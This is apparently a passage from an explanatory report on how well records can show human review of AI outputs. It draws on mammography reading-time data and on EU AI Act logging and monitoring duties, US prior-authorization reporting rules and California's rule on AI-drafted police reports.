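Logs should keep individual review times as well as averages. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, examined 441,276 readings of mammograms in Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists read every examination. The recorded times ran from zero seconds to 4 hours 47 minutes. The researchers treated the 289 zeros as registration errors. They also excluded 2,792 readings of more than ten minutes, assuming the radiologist had been interrupted or distracted,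 or had forgotten to log out.

Those long readings were 0.6% of the total, but excluding them lowered the mean from 48 to 41 seconds. With the formula used for Cigna's review times, this lowers the largest possible share of readings that lasted at least a minute from 80% to 68%. The median was 25 seconds with or without them, so at most half of the readings lasted that long, a tighter limit than the mean alone can give.

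### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require all of these records. The EU's AI Act has the broadest relevant duties, but most of them don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Screening software would probably fall under the later date. A chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief may not count as high-risk.

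Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

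*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could learn from them who checked a match and roughly when, but the article doesn't require a record of whether that person agreed with the AI.

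Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for breast screening, where many interval cancers appear in the second or third year. A regulator could argue that the purpose of screening requires a longer period, but the article doesn't specify one.

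Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The data may come from the organisations using the system. The article is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, but that chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template could include random audits of signed outputs, which the articles on logging, use and monitoring don't mention.

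*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of data such as inputs, outputs and timestamps aren't enough to comply with the Act when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when someone exercised oversight, what they repaired and who made the final decision. This is one interpretation of the law, illustrated with an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot. Such a log would show the errors that reviewers caught, but someone would still have to check signed outputs against the source to find the ones they missed.

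It is also unclear how much review the Act will demand. Hovda and colleagues understand it to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, but note that the procedures still need defining and might one day allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. In that case no one would sign off on those images, so there would be no miss rate to measure and every AI error would reach the patient.

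In the United States, a federal rule lets insurers publish their prior authorization results as percentages, without the underlying counts. KFF reports that the government's updated instructions for 2027 describe the counts as "expected" but still not mandatory. A rule proposed in 2026 would require them, along with the number of requests that remain denied after appeal. With those counts, anyone could calculate the range of possible overturn rates for each insurer.

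None of this would show whether an AI was involved. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report, for certain requests, how many they approved or denied using technology such as AI. That would give the number of AI-assisted decisions, but not how many of them were wrong.

California's law on police reports comes closest to providing what an auditor needs, because it already requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft. An auditor with access to the footage could check both the draft and the signed report against it, but the record-keeping requirement doesn't make anyone do this.
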